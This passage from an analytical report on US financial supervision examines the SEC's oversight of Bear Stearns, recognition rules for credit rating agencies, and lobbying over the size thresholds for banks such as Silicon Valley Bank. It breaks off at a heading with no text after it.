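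The SEC's liquidity test measured whether a bank could survive for a year without unsecured loans. The SEC assumed that lenders would continue to make secured loans, which they could recover by selling the borrower's collateral. In March 2008, lenders refused Bear Stearns some secured loans even when the collateral was high-quality and worth more than the loan. The bank had partly anticipated the problem. From November 2006 it worked to get lenders to commit in advance, and it tracked its likely cash flows over 60 days, a period much closer to the length of a real crisis.

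The staff blamed a run by lenders and said the Inspector General had confused a shortage of liquidity with a shortage of capital. They compared the programme to a ten-foot levee, built where international standards called for eight feet, that was hit by a fifteen-foot storm surge. The Inspector General argued that more capital might have reassured the lenders. By March 2008 investors wanted 4.6 percentage points more interest on Bear Stearns's ten-year bonds than on US government debt, which suggests they already doubted its finances. The two explanations are compatible, since lenders are more likely to run from a bank they think has too little capital.

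#### What the staff saw

Before Bear Stearns joined the programme, SEC staff knew that the bank's holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and sometimes exceeded its internal limits. They also knew that the bank borrowed heavily and that its risk managers were short of staff, sometimes lacked mortgage expertise, worked too closely with the traders they were supposed to check, and used outdated models. Yet the Inspector General found that SEC staff made no effort to limit the mortgage holdings or the borrowing, and found no evidence that they pressed the bank to raise capital before March 2008.

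The staff answered that mortgages were Bear Stearns's well-known business strategy. They saw their job as checking that the bank measured and controlled its risks, not choosing its business. This view of supervision is defensible, but it is hard to reconcile with their statement that they had told other members to cut concentrated exposures. They also said they had repeatedly discussed the riskier mortgages with the bank's risk officers. That answers the charge that they failed to notice the danger, but they could still have failed to act on it.

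#### Approval before the inspection was finished

The SEC admitted four of the five banks before finishing their entry inspections. It approved Bear Stearns in November 2005, before inspectors sent the bank their formal letter listing problems. One problem was that the bank did not keep the working papers from its internal audits. SEC staff had agreed that they had to resolve this before approval, and they said the bank promised to keep the papers. The Inspector General objected that nobody had verified the promise, but the staff said their later use of the papers confirmed it.

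The staff also pointed out that the commissioners knew the inspections were unfinished when they voted. The approvals were therefore less careless than they first appear, but still not wise. A voluntary supervisor has the most bargaining power before it admits a firm, when the firm still wants something from it. By approving the banks before finishing the inspections, the SEC gave up some of that power.

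#### How far to trust the audit

The Division of Trading and Markets called the audit "fundamentally flawed". It complained that the auditors had not interviewed its senior managers, and that their outside expert, the finance professor Albert Kyle, had spent only three hours with its staff before writing his part. The Inspector General replied that the auditors had spoken to the division's managers weekly, and sometimes daily, for five months, and that the division had left two sets of questions unanswered. The division still accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it.

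The audit relied heavily on internal SEC notes, which may not record every warning the staff gave Bear Stearns. The Inspector General did not try to establish why the bank collapsed and had no specific evidence that any of the failings contributed. The audit is therefore stronger evidence of weak supervision than of what better supervision would have prevented.

### Did the 2004 rule cause the rise in leverage?

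Leverage here means a bank's assets divided by its equity (its assets minus its debts). Bear Stearns had leverage of about 33 to 1 before it collapsed, so a fall of about 3% in its assets' value would have wiped out its equity.

Many people blame the 2004 rule for this. Lee Pickard, a former director of the SEC division that regulates brokers, wrote in American Banker in August 2008 that the old rule had limited brokers' debt to 12 times their capital, and that the SEC had removed this limit for members of the programme. Labaton gave a similar account in the New York Times that October, writing that the banks had used the looser rule to take on much more debt.

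The Division of Trading and Markets, then under Erik Sirri, rejected Pickard's account in its reply to the Inspector General. The old rule offered brokers two tests, one of which capped debt as a multiple of capital. The other, available since 1975, required capital of at least 2% of certain sums, mostly money that customers owed the broker. The five banks' brokers used the second test, so the SEC had no 12-to-1 limit to remove. Both tests applied only to the broker, whereas the 33-to-1 figure is for the whole Bear Stearns group.

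GAO likewise reported that neither the brokers nor their parent companies had an explicit leverage limit before or after the change. Sirri repeated the correction in a speech in April 2009. In a 2012 review of books about the crisis, the economist Andrew Lo used the episode as an example of a mistaken story that many experts had accepted.

GAO's figures for the other four banks show how much each had in assets for every dollar of equity at the end of its financial year:

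| | 1998 | 2003 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 18.7 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 23.7 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 17.2 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 31.9 |
| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 24.2 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |

Three of the four banks had higher leverage in 1998 than in 2006, so the old rule did not prevent high leverage. But all four had higher leverage in 2006 than in 2003, the last year before the SEC adopted the new rule, so the comparison with 1998 does not show that the new rule had no effect.

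The SEC did not admit the first bank until December 2004, so the new capital method can explain hardly any of that year's increase in leverage. Between 2004 and 2006, leverage rose by 4.2 at Morgan Stanley and by a little over 2 at Goldman Sachs and Lehman Brothers, but fell slightly at Merrill Lynch.

The jump in Merrill Lynch's leverage in 2007 is poor evidence of new borrowing, because heavy mortgage losses reduced its equity that year. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $4 billion of equity has leverage of 25. If it loses $1 billion, its assets fall to $99 billion and its equity to $3 billion, so its leverage rises to 33 without any new borrowing.

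The rule could still have encouraged some borrowing, because smaller deductions let a broker hold more securities with the same capital. SEC staff told GAO that the brokers generally did not use it this way, and that most of their leverage came from collateral-backed transactions with customers and trading partners. Officials at one former member attributed its higher leverage to market conditions and business opportunities. Both groups had reasons to defend the programme, and GAO did not isolate the rule's effect. The figures support at most a modest contribution from the rule in 2005 and 2006.

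A better criticism is that the SEC gained influence over the parent companies but did not use it to limit their leverage. Its staff thought leverage limits were crude, because they treat a government bond and an emerging-market share as equally risky and encourage banks to move risks off their balance sheets. Banking regulators still used a leverage limit alongside their risk-based rules, to protect against risks those rules missed. They generally required capital of at least 3% or 4% of assets, which allows leverage of roughly 33 or 25 times. The 4% requirement would probably have constrained Morgan Stanley and Bear Stearns in 2006, but not Goldman Sachs or Merrill Lynch.

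### Was the voluntary arrangement to blame?

When Cox ended the programme, he said the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the SEC's mandate. He traced the audits' main findings to the SEC's lack of specific legal authority over the parent companies.

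The Inspector General's complaint is that SEC staff never asked Bear Stearns for the most important changes. Weak legal powers would better explain the failure there if the bank had refused changes the SEC asked for. Cox may still be partly right, because supervisors who fear losing a member may avoid making demands. The staff acknowledged that the banks' ability to leave caused tension when the SEC wanted tougher requirements. But they also said they had the authority to make a bank raise capital, and they had little reason to fear that Bear Stearns would leave over a modest request, because membership was valuable to it.

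The capital and liquidity standards are a more convincing explanation. Bear Stearns passed the SEC's tests in the week it collapsed, and it would have passed the same tests under a mandatory programme. Cox partly conceded this when he told the Inspector General that the programme had borrowed its measures from commercial banking "with unfortunate results". But the SEC still had some discretion under the international standards, because supervisors were also supposed to expect more than the minimum from riskier banks and to step in early.

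In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in March 2009, the law professor John Coffee argued that three SEC employees were no match for a bank the size of Merrill Lynch, which could hire scores of economists and financial analysts. The unfinished inspections support him. The monitors' notes count against the simplest version of his argument, because the small teams did notice the mortgage holdings, the leverage and the weak models. But noticing that a model is out of date takes much less work than calculating how much capital the bank needs and defending that number against the bank's experts. A larger staff might have been more willing to insist on changes.

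Mandatory supervision also failed in these years. IndyMac, a large mortgage lender, had no choice about its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had legal powers to intervene. GAO cites a review by the Treasury's Inspector General, which found that the office had given IndyMac satisfactory ratings despite concerns about its capital, and had acted too late when that capital appeared to fall below the minimum.

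Cox's verdict is therefore too broad. Flawed standards and the staff's reluctance to go beyond them explain more of Bear Stearns's collapse than the bank's right to leave the programme does. The voluntary arrangement probably did more harm at the start, when the SEC had to offer lighter capital rules to attract the banks it wanted to make safer.

### The brokers outside the programme

The SEC had a separate, mandatory system for brokers outside the programme. Congress authorised it in 1990 in response to the failure of Drexel Burnham Lambert. It required brokers that belonged to a larger group and had more than $20 million of capital to file quarterly and annual reports on the finances and risks of their parents and affiliates.

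One full-time employee and one part-time accountant ran this system. The companion audit, report 446-B in the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), found that nearly a third of the firms had failed to file the required reports. The staff tracked 146 brokers but reviewed only six in depth, and those reviews were late. They planned to begin regularly monitoring ten more during the 2008 financial year, but by August they had not reviewed any of them in detail. The staff said that the system's "temporary" rules, which dated from 1992, made too many firms file, but they had taken no steps to change them.

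By comparison, about 15 people supervised the seven groups that were in the CSE programme or its smaller sister scheme after Bear Stearns collapsed. These groups held 70% of the cash that customers of US brokers could withdraw on demand, but only 21% of customer accounts. The six brokers that the staff reviewed in depth under the mandatory system held 11% of the cash and 43% of the accounts. The SEC had therefore concentrated its staff on the right firms if judged by cash, but on the wrong ones if judged by the number of accounts.

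The entry threshold may have left out some firms that mattered. The Inspector General warned that several large firms with many customers and unregulated affiliates might endanger the financial system, and that most of them could not have qualified for the CSE programme. The auditors did not study how dangerous these firms were, so the warning is a reason to question the threshold but does not show that it was too high. Making supervision mandatory would not have been enough, because these firms' brokers already had to file risk reports and the SEC read few of the reports it received.

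In February 2026 the SEC exempted about 35 more small brokers from filing. If its staff still read only a small share of the reports, the SEC loses little and the firms save some work. But a broker's size is a poor guide to whether its reports are worth reading, because the SEC collects them to find trouble elsewhere in the group, and a small broker can have a large and reckless parent.

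## How recognition rules protected established credit rating agencies

A credit rating agency publishes opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. From 1975, many US laws gave weight only to ratings from agencies that SEC staff had recognised, and the staff mainly recognised agencies that investors across the country already relied on. This test was an entry threshold, though it set no numerical minimum. Unrecognised agencies struggled to meet it because it was hard to win the clients they needed to qualify without already being recognised. Congress replaced the test in 2006, but the three agencies that passed it in 1975, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, still issue most ratings.

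### From brokers' haircuts to a general licence

The SEC created the status of "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" (NRSRO) in 1975 for its net capital rule. The rule let brokers deduct less from the value of bonds when calculating their capital if an NRSRO had rated the bonds investment grade, because such bonds were usually easier to sell and steadier in price. The SEC had to limit whose ratings counted so that brokers could not hold less capital by finding a lenient agency.

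Other rule-makers then used the term too. The SEC's *Report on the Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies* (2003) lists many examples. Money market funds could generally buy only short-term debt with one of the top two grades from a recognised agency, or unrated debt of similar quality. Congress used the status to define mortgage securities in 1984 and investment-grade bonds in 1989. California used it to limit what insurers could buy, and El Salvador let recognised agencies register there.

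By the mid-1970s the largest agencies were charging borrowers for ratings, which made recognition more valuable. A company that wanted to sell debt to money market funds usually needed a rating from a recognised agency, so a rating from an unrecognised one, however accurate, was an extra expense.

Agencies accepted little oversight in return for recognition. They rated the energy company Enron a good credit risk until four days before it filed for bankruptcy in 2001. Senate staff who investigated found few ways to hold the agencies accountable.

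### The recognition test

SEC staff granted recognition through no-action letters, promising not to recommend enforcement against brokers who relied on an agency's ratings. The most important factor was whether the main users of ratings in the United States considered the agency credible and reliable. The staff also looked at the agency's finances, the size and quality of its workforce, its methods and its independence from the companies it rated. They published no minimum for any of these, so applicants did not know how many analysts or clients would be enough.

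In 1997 the SEC proposed writing its national recognition test into its rules. The Justice Department objected that the test was likely to create a "nearly insurmountable barrier" to new rating agencies. It suggested provisional recognition for 12 to 18 months for those set up by established banks, insurers or accounting firms, which would have given them the legal status while they looked for clients. The SEC never acted on its proposal, and its staff kept using the test.

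In 1994, a Japanese agency, Nippon Investors Service, suggested numerical minimums of $50 million of capital, 100 rated issuers and 30 full-time analysts. This size cutoff might have protected incumbents less than the recognition test did, because a well-funded newcomer could have met most of it by raising money and hiring people. But it would have kept out very small agencies. Egan-Jones and Demotech, two of the ten agencies registered at the end of 2024, reported only 20 and 3 analysts.

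### Who got in and who waited

| Date | Recognised or registered agencies | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3 | SEC staff recognised S&P, Moody's and Fitch |
| January 2003 | 3 | Staff had added four agencies by 1991, but all four had disappeared in mergers |
| April 2005 | 5 | Staff had added Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS) and A.M. Best |
| May 2007 | 7 | Staff had added two Japanese agencies |
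| Mid-2012 | 9 | Agencies now registered under the 2006 Act |
| December 2024 | 10 | |

The four agencies that SEC staff recognised between 1982 and 1991 were Duff & Phelps, McCarthy Crisanti & Maffei, IBCA and Thomson BankWatch. They had been issuing ratings for 8 to 17 years by the time they were recognised, and IBCA and Thomson BankWatch were initially recognised only for the debt of banks and other financial firms. Mergers later brought all four into Fitch. The SEC's *Definition of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization* (2005) counted nine agencies that the staff had recognised, of which five remained.

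As the SEC argued in 2003, these four cases show that the barrier could be overcome. But SEC staff recognised no new agency between August 1991 and February 2003, so each merger removed a competitor that could take a decade or more to replace.

LACE Financial, a small agency that rated banks, applied for recognition and received two letters of refusal in 2000. Its president, Barron Putnam, told the SEC in 2002 that the company had stopped growing when BankWatch won recognition. This is the most direct testimony that recognition itself moved business between competitors, though Putnam had an obvious interest in saying so. Sean Egan of Egan-Jones, which also lacked recognition, testified at the same hearings that a firm could grow and sustain itself without it. Other applicants complained that the process was slow and that they could not tell what evidence would persuade the SEC staff.

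### What the 2006 Act changed

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced no-action letters with registration under published criteria. Registration is voluntary, and unregistered agencies may still issue ratings. An agency can register for any of five categories: financial institutions, insurers, companies, asset-backed securities (bonds repaid from pools of loans) and government debt.

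Under the U.S. Code's *Registration of nationally recognized statistical rating organizations*, a new applicant needs written statements from at least ten large institutional investors that have each used its ratings for at least three years. The SEC must then register the applicant unless it finds, for example, that the applicant lacks the money or management to produce ratings with integrity. The SEC may not regulate the agency's rating methods.

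The Act therefore lowered the threshold from acceptance by the country's main users of ratings to statements from ten customers. A new agency still has to find those customers before it is recognised. Agencies that SEC staff had recognised before 2 August 2006 did not need the statements, but the exemption was a small advantage, since S&P or Moody's could easily have found ten customers.

LACE, which the old test had kept out, had registered by February 2008, according to the SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices*. In 2010, a ratings venture set up by Jules Kroll bought LACE. The venture became the Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), one of the main challengers to the big three.

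Registered agencies now face annual examinations and rules on conflicts of interest, which can burden small firms more. One rule bars an agency from issuing a rating requested by a client that provided 10% or more of the agency's revenue in the previous year. An agency with $20 million of revenue reaches that limit with a $2 million client, while S&P, with $3.3 billion in 2023, would reach it only with a client paying $330 million. The rule has a good purpose, because an agency may hesitate to displease such a large client. The SEC has sometimes granted temporary exemptions to small agencies, including KBRA. In March 2026 it refused one to Egan-Jones, which had received an unexpectedly large order. Egan-Jones (2026) complained that the refusal stifled competition.

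The SEC also still turns down applications. In October 2025 Egan-Jones applied to resume rating asset-backed and government securities as a registered agency, and the SEC refused ten months later. *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS* (Corso, 2026) reported that the SEC had found inaccurate information in the application. GlobalCapital's *SEC Charges Rater For Misrepresenting ABS* reported that the SEC had charged the firm with misrepresentations in an earlier application for the same categories. The reported reason for the 2026 refusal was the accuracy of the application, not how widely investors used the firm's ratings.

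### Market shares since 2007

In 2007, when registration started, agencies began reporting how many ratings they had outstanding, so that year is the best available baseline for the old system. The three largest agencies had 98.8% of all ratings that year. Their share was 96% in the SEC's 2012 report, according to Inside Mortgage Finance, and 94.15% at the end of 2023, according to the SEC (2025). They earned 91.9% of the registered agencies' revenue in 2023, down from 94.1% in 2020.

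The big three agencies' share of all ratings overstates their dominance outside government debt, which accounts for more than three-quarters of the total. Many towns and public bodies issue bonds repeatedly, and the big three rate nearly all of them.

| Category | Share of ratings held by the three largest, end of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Government securities | 98.86% |
| Financial institutions | 88.65% |
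| Companies | 86.35% |
| Asset-backed securities | 67.24% |
| Insurers | 58.61% |
| All categories | 94.15% |

Excluding government securities, the three largest agencies had about 79% of outstanding ratings. A.M. Best, which specialises in insurers, had more insurance ratings than any other agency. Counts of outstanding ratings also respond slowly to competition, because they include ratings issued years ago.

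### Why the same three still lead

*An Economic Analysis of the SEC's Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization*, which the Mercatus Center published when there were five recognised agencies, concluded that the recognition rule protected incumbents from competition. Putnam's testimony and the more than 11 years without a new entrant support this. But the three agencies were already the main issuers of ratings before 1975, so the rule cannot have created their lead. If the rule had been the main reason they kept it, their share should have fallen faster once Congress relaxed the rule.

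The slow decline does not show that the old rule was harmless, however. For three decades, the rule gave the incumbents an advantage while they built up track records and client lists, which they kept after 2007.

Reputation matters partly because borrowers need so few ratings. A company that issues a long-term bond with only one rating may have to pay more interest, because investors suspect that it could not get a second one as good. A second rating solves this problem, and a third adds much less. If investors know S&P and Moody's best, a newcomer has to replace one of them, not merely match them. In asset-backed securities, however, one rating may be enough, and DBRS and KBRA have gained most there.

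Pension plans and mutual funds often have written guidelines that name the agencies whose ratings they accept, usually the big three. Some bond indices also name the agencies they accept, and funds that track an index buy the bonds in it. Index funds' share of the assets in long-term US funds grew from 21% at the end of 2011 to 43% ten years later. Open Banker notes that S&P owns one such bond index, iBoxx. Even Fitch, which SEC staff had recognised in 1975, was not included in J.P. Morgan's high-yield bond indices until the late 2010s.

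KBRA is registered in all five categories, so its results help to separate these explanations. In 2023 it rated 63% by value of new US commercial mortgage securities without government backing, more than Moody's or S&P. (The agencies' shares add up to more than 100% because several agencies usually rate each deal.) That year it rated only 1.5% of new collateralised loan obligations, which are bonds backed by pools of company loans. The law treats both as asset-backed securities, so registration cannot explain the difference. Investors' habits and the agencies' reputations in each market are more likely explanations. The old recognition rule probably prolonged the incumbents' lead, but these habits and reputations now do more to sustain it.

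### What the incumbents asked for

In 1998, the recognised agencies wrote to the SEC about the standards they wanted. S&P asked for existing national recognition, which it already had, to be the only standard. Moody's suggested abolishing the qualifications or, failing that, making national recognition the only one, judged partly by how well a newcomer's rating scale matched those of recognised agencies. Duff & Phelps, then still independent, wanted to require experience across a wide range of markets and industries, which would have hurt specialists.

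Some outsiders held similar views. Egan-Jones also wanted national recognition to be the main criterion. Gregory Root of DBRS told the SEC in November 2002, three months before DBRS received its SEC designation, that the barriers needed to be high, though not insurmountable.

The best evidence for capture is that the Justice Department wanted to loosen the test, S&P wanted to keep it, and the test stayed. This does not show that S&P's letter had any effect, because SEC staff had been using the test for more than 20 years and the SEC had proposed to formalise it before these letters arrived. The SEC then took no action, citing concerns about the proposed standards and the wider reviews of rating agencies that followed. Incumbents may still have helped to discourage a change.

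There is even less evidence that the agencies obtained the original rule. The SEC's 2003 history gives an administrative reason for it and mentions that the New York Stock Exchange was already using ratings to set haircuts, but it records no request from the agencies. The 1998 letters also cannot show who shaped the 2006 Act, including its exemption for agencies that were already recognised.

Showing capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense would also require evidence that the strict test harmed the public. More competition might have produced better ratings, but it might also have helped borrowers shop for generous ones. Insurers can benefit from generous ratings too, because they can hold less capital against highly rated investments. Small and medium-sized agencies now issue more than 80% of the unpublished ratings on insurers' investments, and state insurance regulators have warned of rating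 shopping because agencies increasingly disagree about the same security.

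## How lobbying moved mandatory cutoffs for US banks and swap dealers

The rules for large US banks and swap dealers are mandatory, so their size cutoffs are coverage thresholds, and a firm gains by staying below them. The lobbying over these cutoffs is unusually well documented. In 2015, for example, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) asked Congress in writing to raise the threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Congress adopted that figure in 2018, and SVB failed in March 2023 with about $212 billion in assets.

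The cutoff for swap dealers moved further in relative terms. In 2010, US regulators proposed to exempt firms that dealt in no more than $100 million of swaps a year. They adopted a limit of $8 billion in 2012 and made it permanent in 2018.

### The complaint about $50 billion

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. The Act required the Federal Reserve (the Fed) to set stricter standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion of assets. These covered capital, liquidity, stress tests and plans for winding the company down if it failed.

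By 2015 few people defended the $50 billion cutoff. Richard Shelby, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened a hearing that March by complaining that nobody had properly explained where it came from (*Examining the Regulatory Regime for Regional Banks*, 2016). Oliver Ireland, a lawyer who had spent 26 years at the Fed, cited a government study of banks above the cutoff, which found that the risk they posed to the financial system varied by a factor of more than 100. He preferred a test that also considered a bank's complexity, its links to other institutions and how easily others could replace its services. Another lawyer, Kini (2015), told a House committee that a bank does not suddenly become important to the system when it grows from $49 billion to $51 billion, and that the cutoff had not risen as the economy grew.

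Senator Sherrod Brown replied that Congress had meant the rules to cover more than the banks whose failure would threaten the whole system. National City, a regional bank in Cleveland, had not survived 2008, and thousands of employees and the city had suffered. Congress had also told regulators not to treat a $50 billion bank like a $2 trillion one, so they could adjust many of the standards without changing the threshold.

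These complaints justify some change, but not an increase to $250 billion. If the problem was that the threshold was fixed, Congress could have linked it to the size of the US economy, which grew by a little under 40% in dollar terms between 2010 and 2018. That would have raised the threshold to about $70 billion. If the problem was that assets are a poor measure of risk, the remedy was to add a second test of the kind Ireland described, because a higher threshold based on assets alone would still measure risk poorly.

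### What Silicon Valley Bank asked for

SVB took deposits mainly from technology and life-science companies and their investors. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, told the senators that the bank would soon reach $50 billion and that $250 billion was a more appropriate threshold, The Lever reported in the week of the failure. He argued that SVB's activities were low-risk and that, without a change, it would have to divert money from lending to compliance "without any meaningful corresponding reduction in risk" (quoted in The Post Millennial).

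The Senate committee printed Becker's statement among the written submissions to its hearing. Becker did not testify in person, and none of the four witnesses was from SVB. Mother Jones (2023) describes Becker as appearing before the Senate, and calls this the start of a half-million-dollar lobbying effort that led to the 2018 law.

Congress might well have passed the same law without SVB's lobbying, which cost half a million dollars over about four years and was a small part of the campaign for a higher cutoff. Regions Bank, with $120 billion of assets, sent its treasurer to testify for a coalition of regional banks, and Fifth Third Bank and two other banking coalitions submitted statements. The hearing record also includes press reports that the president of one regional Federal Reserve Bank had endorsed a higher cutoff and that another was open to changes. Becker's statement is good evidence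 of what SVB wanted, but it doesn't show that SVB's lobbying led to the law.

The largest banks had little to gain from the change because they were far above both the old and new cutoffs. Shelby argued that the $50 billion cutoff might help them by putting heavy compliance costs on much smaller regional rivals. As one would expect for a mandatory rule, the firms that lobbied hardest were between the two cutoffs or about to cross the old one.

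### Which rules SVB escaped

The 2018 law exempted banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets from the stricter standards, but let the Fed apply them to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Fed used this discretion to sort large banks into four categories, and it gave the lightest requirements to Category IV, which SVB later joined.

SVB had just passed $50 billion when the law took effect, according to Fortune (2023). Two months later, the Fed also raised the threshold for its large-bank supervision group from $50 billion to $100 billion. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review estimates that this delayed tougher supervision of SVB by at least three years. In the meantime, a team of about eight supervised the bank, using examiners who mostly dealt with smaller banks. Planned supervision hours for SVB fell by more than 40%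 between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic.

SVB then tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It moved to the large-bank group in February 2021, with a new team of 20, and its average assets passed $100 billion that June. Even then, many of the rules did not apply immediately, because they allowed long transition periods. The Federal Reserve compared SVB's requirements with those it would have faced under the earlier rules:

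| Requirement | Earlier rules | Rules in force when SVB failed |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test run by the Fed | First in 2020, then every year | First due in 2024, then every two years |
| Stress tests run by the bank | Twice a year | None after 2018 |
| Internal test of liquidity under stress | Monthly | Quarterly, from the third quarter of 2022 |
| Enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress | Full requirement | None yet; a 70% version due in late 2023 |
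| Unrealised losses on securities available for sale | Deducted from capital | Not deducted, because SVB had opted out |
| Plan for winding down the parent company | First due in 2019 | None |

### Would the old rules have saved it?

SVB had put much of its new money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, the day regulators closed it.

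The Fed calculated that SVB would have fallen about 9% ($8 billion of liquid assets) short of the full liquidity requirement in December 2022 and 17% ($14 billion) short in February 2023. This is the most specific evidence that the looser rules mattered, but it has two limits.

First, the full requirement under the earlier rules applied to banks with at least $250 billion of assets or at least $10 billion of foreign exposure, not to every bank above $50 billion. SVB met the foreign exposure threshold in 2020, though the Fed acknowledges that the bank might have kept its exposure below $10 billion to avoid the requirement. Bankregblog's *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks* explains that other banks above $50 billion faced a milder version, effectively 70% of the full one. SVB held enough to meet the 70% version in the later rules, so it would probably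 have met the earlier one too.

Second, $14 billion is only about a tenth of the $140 billion that depositors withdrew or were about to withdraw. No realistic liquidity rule would have required the bank to hold enough to pay them all.

The capital rule would have made less difference than it seems. A $1.9 billion deduction for losses on securities available for sale would have cut SVB's main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the 7% it needed to avoid restrictions on dividends and bonuses. Most of SVB's losses were on securities it had said it would hold to maturity, and neither set of rules counted those losses.

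The stress tests might have missed the danger too. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that the Fed's harshest scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates on government debt would fall. A bank whose problem was rising rates could have passed easily.

The Fed's better argument is that SVB might have behaved differently in the years before the run. It would have had to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter, run its own tests against its weaknesses and answer to a larger team from about 2018. It might then have held shorter-term securities or grown more slowly. This is plausible, but nobody can calculate how likely it was, and the Fed says it is difficult to separate the causes of a single failure.

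### Powers that supervisors did not use

The main counter-argument is that Fed supervisors already had enough power to make SVB fix its problems. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. It had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. Examiners noted weaknesses in this area in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but they sent only advice until November 2022, when they issued a formal finding. They also rated the bank's management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021.

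The liquidity tests are the clearest example, because SVB failed them under the looser rules. It became subject to the internal test in July 2022 and repeatedly fell short. According to the Fed's review, these shortfalls broke the regulation and should have led to a demand for immediate action. Supervisors instead accepted that the shortfall was "operational". They then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to improve its risk management, but SVB collapsed before they delivered it.

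The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, accepts the Fed's criticism of SVB's managers and supervisors but rejects its criticism of the 2018 law, blaming inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises instead. The Fed's review, which Michael Barr led as vice chair for supervision, links the law more closely to supervisors' inaction. Staff told the reviewers that after 2018 they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021 they dropped a planned agreement about SVB's computer systems because they thought policymakers would not support it. No written policy required this approach, so the evidence is mostly staff recollection.

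A second review reached a different conclusion. Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, commissioned it from the consultancy Starling and announced its first findings in September 2026. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that supervisors knew or should have known of the main weaknesses by March 2022. Starling blamed their delay on a long-standing fear of acting without certainty and on confusion about who could decide. It found that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Randal Quarles, the vice chair who oversaw them, had caused the delay.

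Both reviews come from officials with a stake in the answer. Barr favoured stricter rules, while Bowman had voted for the 2019 rule. In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators questioned Starling's connections to Quarles. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reported that several former Fed employees had refused to take part. The Fed had not released Starling's full report when Bowman announced the findings.

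The reviews' findings conflict less than the politicians' claims, because the higher threshold and the supervisors' inaction mattered at different times. The threshold explains why the larger supervisory team took over SVB in 2021 rather than around 2018, but not why that team, with 20 people and a list of serious problems, acted so slowly in 2022. That slowness also weakens the case that an earlier transfer would have saved the bank, since the same institution would have been supervising it. Still, supervisors would have had three more years, and SVB was much smaller and easier to change in 2018.

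### Bank thresholds in 2026

The Fed now wants to raise the thresholds again. In January 2026 Bowman proposed adjusting them by nominal GDP, which reflects both inflation and economic growth. American Banker's *Bowman details regulatory relief agenda for community banks* quotes her as calling this "a simple solution". In *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*, Risk Quantum calculated that five banks would leave Category III, the next level above SVB's, and that two more, Synchrony and Flagstar, would fall below the large-bank threshold. An analyst quoted by Banking Dive estimated that the $100 billion threshold would rise to about $140 billion to $150 billion, and the $250 billion threshold to about $350 billion to $370 billion.

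Indexing the thresholds is sensible, but the result depends on the starting year. Both estimates start from the thresholds the Fed set after the 2018 law. If regulators started from Dodd-Frank's $50 billion in 2010, the threshold would now be a little over $100 billion, because the economy has roughly doubled in dollar terms. On that basis, the Fed's current lower threshold is already about right, and raising it to $142 billion would loosen the rules further.

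Indexing would also make little difference for a bank that grows as fast as SVB did. A bank that triples in two years grows by 42% in about eight months, so it would soon pass the higher threshold too. The transition periods are a bigger problem. SVB crossed the $100 billion threshold in 2021 but would not have had its first Fed stress test until 2024. Shortening these periods for fast-growing banks would reduce that delay without adding any burden for a bank that stays at $90 billion.

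The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says* reported in October 2026 that the Fed would consider new thresholds later in the year, with an update every five years. In testimony on 1 December, Bowman said the Fed was still developing the indexing proposal, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). She argued that some thresholds had not changed in four decades and that this hurt small banks most.

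Separate proposals from March 2026 would reduce how much capital banks on each side of the cutoffs must hold. Total requirements for the main form of bank capital would fall by 4.8% for banks in the two highest categories, 5.2% for those in the next two and 7.8% for smaller banks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). Barr cast the only vote against the proposals at the Fed. Some dollar thresholds in the capital rules would also rise with inflation, according to the Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026).

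One part of the package is stricter. According to summaries by Orrick (2026), a law firm, and the OCC (2026), which regulates national banks, banks with $100 billion to $700 billion of assets would have to count unrealised gains and losses on certain securities in their capital. Banks of SVB's size would again face one of the requirements that the 2019 rule had spared SVB.

The pressure group Better Markets has sued the Fed over the capital proposals, alleging that Bowman secretly met the heads of large banks to manipulate the proposals. The Fed asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because the rules are not final (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). If the case goes ahead, it could produce records of who asked for what. The allegation is so far unproven and concerns capital requirements more than size cutoffs.

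### What banks do near a threshold

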